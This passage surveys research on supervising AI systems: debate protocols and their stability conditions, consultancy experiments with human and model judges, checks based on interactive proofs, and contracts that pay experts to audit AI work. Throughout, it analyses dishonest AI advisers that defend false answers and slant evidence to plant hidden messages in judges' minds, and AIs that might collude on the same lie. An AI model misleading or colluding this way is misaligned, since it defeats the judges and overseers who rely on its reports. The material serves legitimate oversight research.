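For example, suppose the estimator gives an 80 per cent chance that a contract caps the supplier's liability, and the prover objects that this is too high. If the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims imply only 50 per cent, the prover gains 0.3 points on average, before weighting. It would have lost 0.3 points by objecting that 80 per cent was too low. Later rounds carry more weight, so an estimator that lies consistently from the start loses more at the end than it gained earlier.

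Suppose a dishonest prover supports a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator can consistently give each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true and the whole claim a zero chance, because each subclaim is equally likely to be the false one. The prover has to challenge one of the 90 per cent estimates. If it picks a subclaim at random and objects that 90 per cent is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing.

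An honest prover faces a new difficulty, because the estimator could also give low probabilities to true subclaims. The protocol therefore needs a condition that the paper calls *stability*. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*,

Pr(the conclusion changes) ≤ *ρε*

A low *ρ* means that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the whole. Suppose two-thirds of the published studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so *ρ* is 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, one mistake can overturn it, so *ρ* is 10.

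With three levels of splitting, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average of at least 1/*ρ*⁴ points, which is 1/256 when *ρ* is 4 and 1/10,000 when *ρ* is 10. Over the same range, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as *ρ*³, from 64 to 1,000.

This condition makes the protocol unsuitable for true claims when the only arguments the prover can find depend on every step being correct, as many mathematical proofs do. The prover needs just one stable argument, but if it can't find one, it will usually lose even when it is right. An unstable argument doesn't help a false claim win, so the protocol errs toward rejecting true claims rather than accepting false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical proofs and using their protocol for less exact claims.

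They expect legal arguments that combine many pieces of evidence to be stable. But contract reviewers often have to determine whether *any* provision overrides a liability cap. If there are ten schedules and one contains such a provision, the other nine don't make the company any safer. This question has a *ρ* of 10 and no mathematical proof for a computer to check.

Another limitation is that, to match a given prover, the estimator may need to do more work than the prover by a factor that includes 2³*ᵠ*, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. That term is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the protocol is practical only for arguments that split into a few parts at a time. The proof also needed repair because an early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers found and fixed the error and became co-authors.

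### Correct verdicts from slanted transcripts

These results all concern whether the judge reaches the right verdict, but she may take away much more from a debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the AI arguing so wins, but it picks evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked it to address. The judge reaches the right verdict and may also come away blaming the maintenance crew.

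Holland and colleagues studied this using the 2023 protocol for variable human answers. The judge in that protocol accepts any estimate close enough to the true share of raters, so the proposer could raise all its estimates slightly to suggest neglected maintenance and lower them slightly otherwise. They prove that small shifts change the proposer's chance of winning by little more than one percentage point. But the information in the transcript about the hidden message grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds and the square of the shift, until the message is clear. A longer debate can therefore convey more of the message, even if the judge accepts every estimate.

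This measures what an observer could work out from the transcript. It doesn't show that a human judge would notice the hint, or that it would mislead her.

As a partial remedy, the challenger can also object when the proposer's estimates have been too high or too low on average over recent rounds. The judge then has to check all of those rounds. The method needs a window of more than 256 rounds to catch even the largest shifts the proposer could previously make safely, and a window a hundred times longer to catch shifts a tenth as large. The guarantee covers only a constant shift in one direction, so other ways of slanting the evidence might still go undetected.

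### From equilibrium to trained models

Most of these theorems assume that the AIs already play the game well. In an *equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing its strategy. If honesty wins at equilibrium, the rules don't reward a skilled player for lying. This is useful to know before spending money on training, because under the older rules for dividing an argument, more skill might only make a proposer better at obfuscation.

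Whether training ends up near an equilibrium is a separate question. The 2025 paper has a theorem for approximate equilibria in which the prover chooses a strategy first and the estimator responds, but the approximation must be very close. For three levels of splitting, a *ρ* of 4 and a target of 95 per cent correct answers, the theorem requires that neither AI could gain more than about 0.00004 points by changing its strategy, in a game whose last round alone can be worth up to a point. It also requires that a prover exists that can answer the question and every subclaim correctly and do so with stable arguments, failing each requirement on no more than about one question in 25,600.

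The prover's average score shows whether training has worked, because it falls below a known level if the prover answers wrongly too often. But this guarantee holds only on average over the kind of questions used in training, so the prover could still be wrong about any one contract.

Irving and colleagues worried that training might cycle. Both AIs could learn to be honest and then, with no lies left to expose, lose the ability to expose them. One could then start lying again and win for a while. Keeping earlier versions of the AIs as opponents sometimes prevents this, but the researchers knew of no theory guaranteeing that it would.

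*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* shows that AIs can also settle on a wrong answer without ever finding the winning strategy. In one example, the AIs debate the same yes-or-no question repeatedly, and the proposer can choose between an argument that leads the judge to the truth and one that leads the judge to accept whatever the challenger says. The proposer starts with a random answer and a random argument, and changes them only after losing.

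A quarter of the time, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the argument that proves nothing. If the challenger then agrees, the proposer wins and never changes its answer. Over 1,000 debates, the AIs would give at least 250 wrong answers on average, even though the proposer would expect to lose at most 1.5 debates. A challenger that agrees in this way is still optimal if its only goal is to minimise its worst-case losses, because in the worst case it loses every debate whatever it does. If it instead tries to avoid losses it could have prevented, it always objects, and the expected number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5.

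Opposition between the AIs can hinder learning. The paper constructs a case in which opposed AIs can get half of the questions wrong, while AIs that cooperate to learn what the judge accepts make at most one mistake. It therefore suggests trying cooperative training. If the AIs have aims of their own, however, cooperating might let them agree on the same lie, which Irving and colleagues made debate competitive to prevent. The paper also finds that a few wrong verdicts from the judge can cause a disproportionate number of mistakes.

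A more basic objection in the same paper is that theorists may have misjudged where an AI's advantage over people comes from. Results about PSPACE assume that the AI can carry out enormous computations. The paper argues that the advantage is more likely to come from having learned facts about the world that people haven't, and gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

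By debating, two AIs can narrow a dispute over 1,024 deliveries to one clause that a lawyer can read. But suppose the proposer has learned from thousands of past disputes that a certain supplier never honours its indemnities. If it can't point to particular cases, the debate may not be able to break that claim into smaller steps for her to check.

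## Letting a single AI advise the person who decides

In consultancy, a person questions a single AI adviser and decides whether to rely on its answer. For example, a lawyer might ask whether a supplier is likely to honour its indemnities. Unlike debate, consultancy doesn't need a second AI or a dispute that two AIs can narrow. It also takes fewer resources, so anyone choosing between the two methods needs to know how much accuracy a second, opposing AI adds.

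### Assigned and open consultancy

In *assigned* consultancy, researchers tell the adviser which of two answers to defend, and half the time it is the wrong one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced this form in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a worst case. People who can't tell true answers from false ones may train an AI merely to sound right, and it could then defend a wrong answer as skilfully as a right one. In *open* consultancy, the adviser defends whichever answer it would give if asked directly, as AI advisers in ordinary use nearly always do.

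How good debate looks depends largely on whether it is compared with an assigned adviser or an open one. Suppose a judge believes whatever her adviser says. She is right 50 per cent of the time with an assigned adviser, and 84 per cent of the time with an open adviser that is right 84 per cent of the time. If a debate would make her right 80 per cent of the time, it beats the assigned adviser by 30 percentage points and loses to the open one by four.

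### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues tested something close to open consultancy in 2022. Ten people hired through a data-labelling company chatted with a language model that often made mistakes. Five answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark based largely on practice exams for students and professionals. The other five answered questions about short stories from the QuALITY dataset. They had five minutes per question, too little time to read a story of about 5,000 words. The company paid at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for accuracy.

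| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| Person and model together | 75% | 77% |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone, but they became too confident. When the researchers combined the participants' votes, the group was as confident as the scale allowed on 84 of the 100 exam questions, and about 16 of those answers were wrong. The researchers excluded the best participant on each task, who had outscored the model without any help. They also showed everyone the correct answer after each question, which is feedback that a lawyer asking about a live contract doesn't get.

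Participants credited their success to cross-examining the model. But when Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias*, they found that people were less likely to get an exam question right if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. They suggest, more simply, that some of the gain came from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers on the rest.

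A rough calculation shows that replacing guesses with the model's answers could be enough to explain the result. Suppose a person knows 43 per cent of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest. Alone, she scores 57 per cent, as these participants did. If she accepts the model's answer whenever she would have guessed, and it is right on 57 per cent of those questions, she scores about 76 per cent, almost exactly the observed result. The model did score 57 per cent when asked exam questions directly, although it might do worse on the ones she doesn't know. This strategy doesn't require her to recognise wrong answers, and it stops helping once the model can answer every question she can.

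### Debate against an assigned adviser

Michael and colleagues tested whether an opponent helps a judge who can't see the evidence. They used hard questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. Debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had verified. The debaters and advisers in the main experiment were people. Most of the 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and six belonged to the research team. Judges earned an hourly wage regardless of their score, but a leaderboard ranked them.

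Judges were right in 84 per cent of the debates and 74 per cent of the consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. Advisers defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser, whereas an opponent in a debate has a reason to quote that evidence.

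Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4, then a leading model, replaced the human debaters and advisers. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time in debates and 80 per cent in consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at lying, so judges did better when it defended the wrong answer (87 per cent) than when it defended the right one (74 per cent).

The researchers added consultancy several months after the debates began, and the group of participants changed over that time, which weakens the comparison between human debate and consultancy. They also estimated that a perfect judge would score only about 92.5 per cent, since some questions were ambiguous.

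Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with more persuasive AIs in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters and advisers were mostly versions of GPT-4-Turbo that wrote 16 drafts of each argument and used the one a model rated most persuasive. The researchers recruited 30 people through an annotation platform, trained them and kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and explained their verdicts well. These judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions in the final test. This time, debate had a clear advantage:

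| Study | Debaters and advisers | Judges | Unaided | Assigned adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AIs were. The judge model became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more. It became less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive, because the skill mostly helped advisers defending the wrong answer. Training an adviser to win users' approval could therefore make it less safe to rely on, unless something else keeps it honest.

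In debates where human judges could not ask questions, they were at least 75 per cent confident in their verdicts in 65 per cent of cases, and 94 per cent of those verdicts were right. A law firm could accept such verdicts and escalate the rest to a consultant. Letting judges ask questions during the debate did not improve accuracy.

Much of this depends on the verified quotations. Without them, an AI defending the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge couldn't find out. An AI can easily quote a contract's clauses, but not the basis for its impression that a supplier never honours its indemnities. The models had also been trained to be honest, so the results may not hold for a deceptive model.

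### When the adviser picks its own answer

Hiding a text from the judge leaves her with less information, but a judge may also be unable to solve a problem that she can see in full. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine sets of questions. In three, only the debaters could read the source article. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters but was often a weaker model. The study had no human participants. The debaters and advisers in the main comparison were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

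Debate beat assigned consultancy on every kind of task, but it beat an unaided judge much less consistently. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but letting the judge read the article worked better still. On text questions with nothing hidden, debate slightly helped one of the two mid-strength judges and had no significant effect on the other. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered the questions directly.

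In *open consultancy*, a single AI chooses an answer and defends it to a judge. The AI chose correctly 88 per cent of the time on the hidden-article tasks and 84 per cent on the other text questions, and judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. *Open debate* adds a second AI that has to oppose the first one's choice. Judges caught many more of the first AI's mistakes this way, but they also rejected more of its correct answers.

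Overall, open consultancy was more accurate than open debate on the hidden-article tasks. On the other tasks, the two were about equal for the strongest judge, and consultancy was better for the weaker judges. The researchers got these figures by reusing transcripts in which the side assigned to the AI happened to match its own answer.

Much more capable models have since replaced all of those tested, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. Better models probably make open consultancy harder to beat, because a judge who trusts the adviser makes fewer mistakes when the adviser is right more often.

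### Checking an answer after seeing it

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies of open consultancy with human judges. They chose questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an artificial language) so that most participants would know little about the subject. The AI was right about 75 per cent of them. Participants knew that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

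In the first study, 192 people recruited online each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, for about seven minutes per question. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, as in a very short debate. Everyone received £18.16 and could earn another £6 if an AI that imitated their way of questioning became at least ten points more accurate, but only half of them knew about the bonus. Nobody earned it, and knowing about it made no significant difference to accuracy.

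Participants were right 55 per cent of the time before they talked to the AI and 71 per cent afterwards, still significantly below the AI's own 75 per cent. Those who had read both arguments reached 73 per cent and the others 69 per cent, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. People who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs confirmation.

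The conversations show why questioning the AI only sometimes worked. In 72 cases, a participant gave the right answer although the AI had originally chosen the wrong one. In 20 of these, the AI changed its mind during the conversation and argued for the right answer. In 40 others, the participant caught it in a contradiction, pieced the answer together from its replies, or did both. Participants would not be able to catch an AI in a contradiction if it were wrong but consistent.

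The second study gave people more time and outside sources. It recruited 106 freelancers in the UK, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they stated their initial view, read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also got a list of points to research, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. Participants earned $17.50 a question, and those in the later of two cohorts could also earn $15 for each correct answer.

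People with the list were right 73 per cent of the time and people without it 74 per cent, so after 20 minutes of research neither group was more accurate than the AI's original answer. In the first group of recruits, those with the list did significantly worse than those without it. The list may have been the problem, since experts judged only about 40 per cent of its suggestions likely to help. The difference disappeared in the second group of recruits, who had the accuracy bonus and were told more clearly that they could take longer.

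Online research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. If nine of the ten statements in a wrong answer are true, someone who checks a few will probably find support for it. A lawyer reviewing an AI's opinion on an indemnity could easily do the same by confirming that the cited cases exist without checking whether they apply.

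A separate group of ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73 per cent. Two scored about 88 and 90 per cent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen an AI answer, and two scored 50 and 58 per cent. Seeing the AI's answer may have made the scores of good and bad researchers more similar. Ten people are too few to establish this, and the experimenters had not assigned participants to this group at random.

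The bias can arise without any formal consultancy. Recchia and colleagues point out that a judge who knows, or can guess, what an AI has claimed may be biased before a debate starts. This supports the earlier suggestion that a partner should reach her own conclusion before seeing the AI's.

In 2025, the researchers knew of no published test in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model as adviser. Their own tests covered only simple protocols and questions with two possible answers, so a full debate might still do better. Open consultancy could also be a tougher standard than the version they tested. Roger, who coined the term in 2024, meant an adviser trained to make its chosen answer as convincing as possible, and neither they nor Kenton and colleagues trained their advisers that way.

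### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in the debates about stories had no reason to prefer either answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) studied claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which people often have firm views. Its judges held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs, and they evaluated claims with one AI adviser or with two that argued opposite sides.

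Human judges were 4 to 10 per cent more accurate with debate than with consultancy. According to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debate improved the accuracy of judges with mainstream beliefs by up to 15.2 per cent on the COVID-19 claims. Sceptical judges, who often misjudged the claims at first, improved by 4.7 per cent. Debate therefore helped less when the judges' own beliefs were the main obstacle.

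The researchers also gave language models human-like personas and had them judge the same kinds of debate. When the debaters knew their personas, these models were right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human judges. A model with a persona could be a cheap first judge, but it would still need testing against real people on the questions it was meant to decide.

How much this advantage means in practice again depends on how often the single adviser defends the wrong side.

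### Rewarding the adviser for honesty

Judge accuracy also says little about what a protocol would teach an AI during training. Recchia and colleagues cite work by Sudhir and others (2025) that criticises assigned consultancy as a baseline and proposes a different measure for a benchmark of oversight methods. The measure, called *agent score difference*, captures how much better an AI does by telling the truth than by deceiving the judge:

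agent score difference = average score when arguing for the truth − average score when arguing for a falsehood

Suppose an adviser's answers are right 75 per cent of the time, and it scores one point when the judge accepts an answer and nothing when she rejects it. One judge accepts every answer, while another accepts 72 per cent of the right answers and 36 per cent of the wrong ones.

| | Judge who accepts everything | Judge who discriminates |
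|---|---|---|
| Accepts right answers | 100% | 72% |
| Accepts wrong answers | 100% | 36% |
| Judge's accuracy | 75% | 70% |
| Agent score difference | 0 | 0.36 |

The first judge is more accurate, but the adviser would learn nothing from training on her verdicts, because it earns a point whatever it says. The second judge makes more mistakes but still gives the adviser a reason to be right. A firm with only these two judges would choose the first to decide today's contracts, as long as both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but it would need the second to train next year's adviser.

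With this scoring, the two measures always rank judges in the same order in assigned consultancy, because the score difference is twice the accuracy, minus one. They can rank judges differently in open consultancy, where a judge can be accurate simply by trusting a good adviser. The language-model judges studied by Kenton and colleagues came close to simply trusting their advisers when they found right and wrong ones about equally convincing.

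### Accepting only claims that pass checks

A judge could also ignore how convincing the adviser is and rely only on checks. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a way to do this based on *interactive proofs*, a method from computer science in which a weak verifier tests the claims of a powerful but untrusted prover. The AI adviser makes one fixed claim. In each round, the judge asks for a detail and checks it. Each pass adds evidence, and the judge accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a preset threshold. The judge rejects the claim if any check fails or the agreed number of rounds runs out first.

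Explanations and answers to general questions don't count as evidence, however persuasive they are. A check counts only if, whatever the AI says, it has a known chance of exposing a false claim. Choosing the check at random is one way to ensure this. The person can base questions on earlier answers, as long as the AI can't influence the random choice.

The theorem keeps the probability of accepting a false claim at or below a chosen level *δ*. In a simple case where a false claim passes each check with probability at most *b*, whatever happened before, the probability that it passes *k* checks in a row is at most

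*bᵏ*

The probability of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chance that the AI answers adequately and the chance that the person checks correctly.

Suppose a correctly performed check misses a false claim half the time, and the person performs one check in twenty wrongly. A false claim then has at most a 55 per cent chance of passing each check. The chance that it passes every check is at most slightly more than 5 per cent with five checks, and less than 3 per cent with six. But if the AI answers adequately 98 per cent of the time, a true claim is guaranteed only about a 65 per cent chance of passing six checks, and 49 per cent for ten. For a legal department, this could mean rejecting many good contracts or reviewing them again by other means.

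The method also needs a check that is likely to catch an error, and many contract claims have no such check. If one clause in forty is bad, as in the earlier spot-check example, a lawyer would have to read 38 of the 40 to cut her chance of missing it to 5 per cent, so she might as well read them all. The method works better for claims where any error would show up in many of the possible checks, as in some mathematical calculations.

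The person's error rate can also change during a review. Zhang and colleagues model it as depending on the person's expertise and effort and on how demanding each check is. They also limit the number of rounds to allow for fatigue. Splitting one hard check into several easy ones helps only if each becomes easy enough to offset the extra chances of a mistake.

In their simulations, one language model defended its answers to difficult science and general-knowledge questions, and another challenged them. For some pairs of models but not others, answers that the second model accepted without changes were more accurate than the rest. No people took part, so researchers still need to test how reliably people carry out the checks that the theorem's guarantee depends on.

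### When to add an opponent

Adding an opponent helps the judge catch some of the adviser's mistakes, but it can also make her doubt correct answers. Let *a* be the adviser's accuracy, *g* the extra share of its wrong answers that the judge catches because of the opponent, and *d* the extra share of its right answers that she rejects. The opponent improves overall accuracy when

(1 − *a*)*g* > *ad*

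With an assigned adviser, *a* is 50 per cent, so *g* only has to be larger than *d*. With an open adviser that is right 84 per cent of the time, *g* has to be more than five times as large as *d*. If the adviser is right 95 per cent of the time, *g* has to be more than 19 times as large. This is why the same opponent can look very useful in one experiment and harmful in another.

An organisation also has to consider what each mistake costs. Let *L* be the loss from accepting a wrong answer, *R* the loss from rejecting a right one, and *C* the cost of the extra review. The opponent is worth adding when

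(1 − *a*)*gL* > *adR* + *C*

Suppose an adviser is right about 95 per cent of contract clauses. An opponent would help the lawyer catch another 40 per cent of the adviser's mistakes, but would also make her reject another 10 per cent of its correct answers, each of which would cost $500 in needless negotiation. Reading the opponent's case takes $100 of her time. For a liability cap with $50,000 at stake, the opponent saves $1,000 per clause on average and costs about $150. For a notice period with $200 at stake, it costs the same but saves only $4. With these figures, the opponent is worth using when a wrong answer would cost more than about $7,400.

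The company can estimate *g* and *d* by having lawyers judge old clauses with known answers, some with one adviser and some with two. In this test the first adviser should argue for the answer it chose itself, because assigning it the wrong side half the time would make the opposing adviser look more useful than it is.

One adviser is enough if the lawyer can check its answer directly, for example by reading the single clause it cites. It is also enough for routine questions where the adviser has a good record and mistakes would do little harm. An opponent is most useful when the stakes are high, the lawyer can't read all the evidence herself and both AIs can quote from it. If she is still unsure after hearing both sides, she should take the question to a consultant.

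## Paying the experts

A consultant is useful only if she knows her field and checks the AI's work carefully. A company often can't observe either, so how it pays her matters a great deal. A bad contract can attract people who lack the expertise, or give real experts no reason to read what the AI wrote.

### Contracts before and after a failure

Fuchs and colleagues study who becomes a consultant. In their model, people can't see how much others know, and they can pretend to know more or less than they do. A producer and a consultant sign a *spot contract* after the producer has failed to solve a problem. They sign an *ex-ante contract* before the producer tries, so its terms can also depend on whether she succeeds alone.

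An ex-ante contract has three terms. The consultant pays the producer a fixed fee *f*. If the producer solves the problem alone, she gets a bonus *b* and the consultant keeps the rest of its value. If the consultant has to solve it, the consultant gets a share *s* and the producer gets the rest. As before, a solved problem is worth one dollar, *z* is the producer's knowledge, *m* is the consultant's, and *n* is the number of producers she serves. Their expected payoffs are:

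producer: *f* + *zb* + (*m* − *z*)(1 − *s*)

consultant: *n*[−*f* + *z*(1 − *b*) + (*m* − *z*)*s*]

The producer succeeds alone with probability *z*, and the producer fails but the consultant succeeds with probability *m* − *z*. In a spot contract, the bonus *b* always equals 1 − *f*, where *f* is the fee. A producer who succeeds alone never signs a spot contract and keeps the whole dollar, which equals a fee of *f* plus a bonus of 1 − *f*.

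Under spot contracts, people of middling knowledge work as consultants when they should be working alone. In the earlier example, where answering a question takes 80 per cent as long as doing a task, these people have knowledge between about 0.58 and 0.67. If a solved problem is worth $100, someone with knowledge of 0.62 earns $62 per task by working alone.

The least knowledgeable consultant, at 0.67, buys problems from producers who can solve almost nothing. In the efficient arrangement she pays about $13 for each problem, which leaves her with the $67 she would earn alone. At that price, a person at 0.62 can also sell the problems she fails to solve, which raises her average income to $67. The consultant can't tell whose problem she is buying, and she would solve only 13 per cent of these, compared with 67 per cent of the beginners' problems. If the consultant paid nothing for problems,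 the person at 0.62 would pose as a consultant instead, answer 1.25 questions in the time of one task and earn $77.50. Fuchs and colleagues prove that no spot contract can prevent both the sale of these harder problems and the posing as a consultant.

An ex-ante contract can, because it makes the producer agree to share her successes before she knows whether she will have any. For this example, their equations give the following terms:

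| Producer's knowledge | Consultant's knowledge | Fixed fee | Bonus for solving alone | Producer's average pay | Average pay working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | $13 | $54 | $13 | $0 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | $12 | $70 | $26 | $20 |
| 0.4 | 0.93 | $7 | $86 | $41 | $40 |
| 0.58 | 1 | $0 | $100 | $58 | $58 |

The person at 0.62 would make about $60 by posing as a producer at 0.4 and at most $61 as a consultant, so she does better by staying out.

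The consultant in these contracts is the *residual claimant*, who keeps the output left after paying everyone else. She gets the full value of every problem she helps to solve, so *s* = 1. This keeps less knowledgeable people out of consulting because a consultant's pay falls steeply as her knowledge falls. The best consultant in the example earns $125. If consultants got only half the value of the problems they helped to solve, someone at 0.67 would still earn about $96 by consulting, and less knowledgeable people would become consultants too. When consultants get the full value, her pay falls to exactly the $67 she could earn alone.

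The market collapses if consultants earn a fixed fee whatever the result. Producers earn more when they know more, but consultants would all earn the same, so if consulting attracted anyone, it would also attract everyone who knew less than that person. Fuchs and colleagues give the example of an ordinary person who puts on a white robe and offers to do brain surgery. Later work by Fuchs and Garicano found that even a simple form of certification restores some of the lost efficiency.

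Spot contracts can work when questions are quick to answer, because then nobody needs to work alone. If knowledge is also spread evenly, a spot contract with the right mix of fees and shares is efficient. Fuchs and colleagues suggest this may explain the rise of online exchanges such as InnoCentive, which had more than 300,000 registered problem-solvers in 2013. InnoCentive paid only for success, and their model suggests adding fixed payments would improve the matching.

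### What carries over to AI producers

A company trains its AI producers instead of paying them. A system can't refuse the job or become a consultant, and the company can test it on old contracts, so only the expert's knowledge remains hidden. Fuchs and colleagues show that when only one side has hidden knowledge, it is efficient to make that side the residual claimant. For example, an expert could buy the problems the AI didn't solve and keep the value of those she solves. If each problem costs $50 and is worth $100 when solved, an expert who expects to solve three-quarters of them would buy, and one who expects to solve a quarter would not.

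The greater difficulty is that often nobody can observe whether a problem is solved. A badly drafted liability cap may come to light only in a dispute years later, or never. When the result can't be observed, the company has to pay by the hour, and in the model the market collapses under hourly pay. The company must rely on licences, tests and past records to find out which experts are worth asking.

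The producer's side of the contract is also a bad training reward. It pays a bonus for solving a problem alone but not for solving one with help, so it would encourage an AI system to guess instead of asking for help.

### Why reliable AI is expensive to check

Fuchs and colleagues do not model the expert's effort, but an expert checking an AI's work can approve it without reading it. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described a *human–AI contracting paradox*, in which an AI system becomes more expensive to check as it becomes more reliable. Yin, Su and Li generalise this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

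Suppose a careful review costs a lawyer $5 of effort and catches 80 per cent of errors. The company can't see whether she did it. It can see only whether the contract later goes wrong, and it pays her if nothing does. If the AI makes an error with probability *p*, her review raises the chance of payment from 1 − *p* to 1 − 0.2*p*, a gain of 0.8*p*. The payment must therefore be at least

5 / (0.8*p*)

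or $62.50 at an error rate of 10 per cent and $625 at 1 per cent. At 1 per cent, a lawyer who approved everything unread would still collect the $625 for 99 contracts out of 100.

A company may reasonably decide that such a review isn't worth buying. If it could watch the lawyer work and pay her $5, a review at the 1 per cent error rate would be worthwhile whenever an error cost more than $625. Because it can't watch her, it pays about $624 on average, and the review is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about $78,000. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Bastani and Cachon's work implies that rational managers may delay adopting advanced AI, rely on it entirely and accept some failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

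These figures assume that the lawyer can never lose money. If she could, a fee of $6.25 with a $625 penalty for each failure would give her the same incentive at an average cost of $5. But she would sometimes pay $625 for an error that even careful work misses, and most experts would want more money to accept that risk.

Paying for whole batches also helps. If the lawyer gets one payment when 100 contracts go through without a failure, about $1,105 is enough at an error rate of 1 per cent. This averages $9 per contract, because she gets nothing for a batch with a failure. She must not learn of a failure partway through, because she would then have no reason to review the rest. If the error rate falls to 0.1 per cent and the batch stays the same size, the average rises to $65.

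Yin, Su and Li prove that if pay depends only on whether the final answers are right, it must rise without limit as *p* falls. This result covers random spot checks and pay for agreeing with other reviewers. When pay is proportional to the number of right answers, it must grow at least as fast as 1/*p*. More complicated rules can slow the growth but can't stop it. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find a similar effect in a model of investment. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so firms have to pay workers more to keep them from shirking.

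Some evidence suggests that people relax when the AI is good. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) relays an account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters judged 44 job applications. Recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) also found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The best policy in that study was to automate the confident cases and give people the uncertain ones.

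Escalation reduces the paradox because it sends experts answers that are more likely to be wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 78 per cent of the flagged answers were wrong, compared with 7 per cent of the others. By the formula above, the company would have to offer about $8 for each flagged answer and about $85 for each unflagged one. The paradox is mainly a problem when auditing answers that nobody escalated.

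### Paying for errors found

The company can also pay the lawyer for each real error she finds. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the bonus still has to be $625, but the company pays it on only 0.8 per cent of contracts, so the cost averages $5 per contract. Yin, Su and Li propose planting errors instead. The AI is made to give a wrong answer on a small share of tasks, which they call sentinel tasks, and the reviewer earns a bonus for each one she corrects. If 5 per cent of contracts contain a planted error, a bonus of $125 gives the lawyer enough reason to review every contract, however reliable the AI is.

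| Lawyer's pay depends on | Payment at 10% error rate | Payment at 1% error rate | Average pay per contract at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure occurring | $62.50 | $625 | $624 |
| Catching a real error | $62.50 | $625 | $5 |
| Catching a planted error | $125 | $125 | $5 |

The averages leave out the cost of verifying catches and making plants.

A bonus for finding real errors makes the lawyer's income very uneven. At an error rate of 1 per cent, she has a 37 per cent chance of earning nothing from 125 careful reviews. The bonus also encourages false alarms. With $625 for each real error and no penalty for a false alarm, she gains by reporting anything that might count as an error, and somebody has to check each report. If each false alarm carried a penalty of about $156, a report would be worthwhile only if she thought it had at least a one in five chance of being right. The company also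 has to be able to confirm that an error is real, and lawyers may disagree about that in contract work.

The company does not need such confirmation for planted errors, because it already knows the right answer. But if the bonus is the only incentive, the lawyer could still raise false alarms, since flagging everything would earn the bonus for every planted error. The company can discourage this by including contracts it knows to be sound and penalising the lawyer for flagging them.

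The planted errors must also be hard to recognise as planted. A lawyer who can tell them from the AI's own errors will look only for them. If the company can invent only crude errors, she will learn to find crude errors. The company could instead use real tasks on which the AI is known to fail, but Yin, Su and Li warn that this can distort the mix of tasks. Planted errors are also dangerous in live work. If 5 per cent of contracts contain a planted error and the lawyer misses a fifth of them, 1 per cent of all contracts would go out with a planted error unless the company removed it. If the AI makes its own errors in 1 per cent of contracts and she misses a fifth of those too, they would remain in only about 0.2 per cent, so the planted errors would do more damage than the AI's own.

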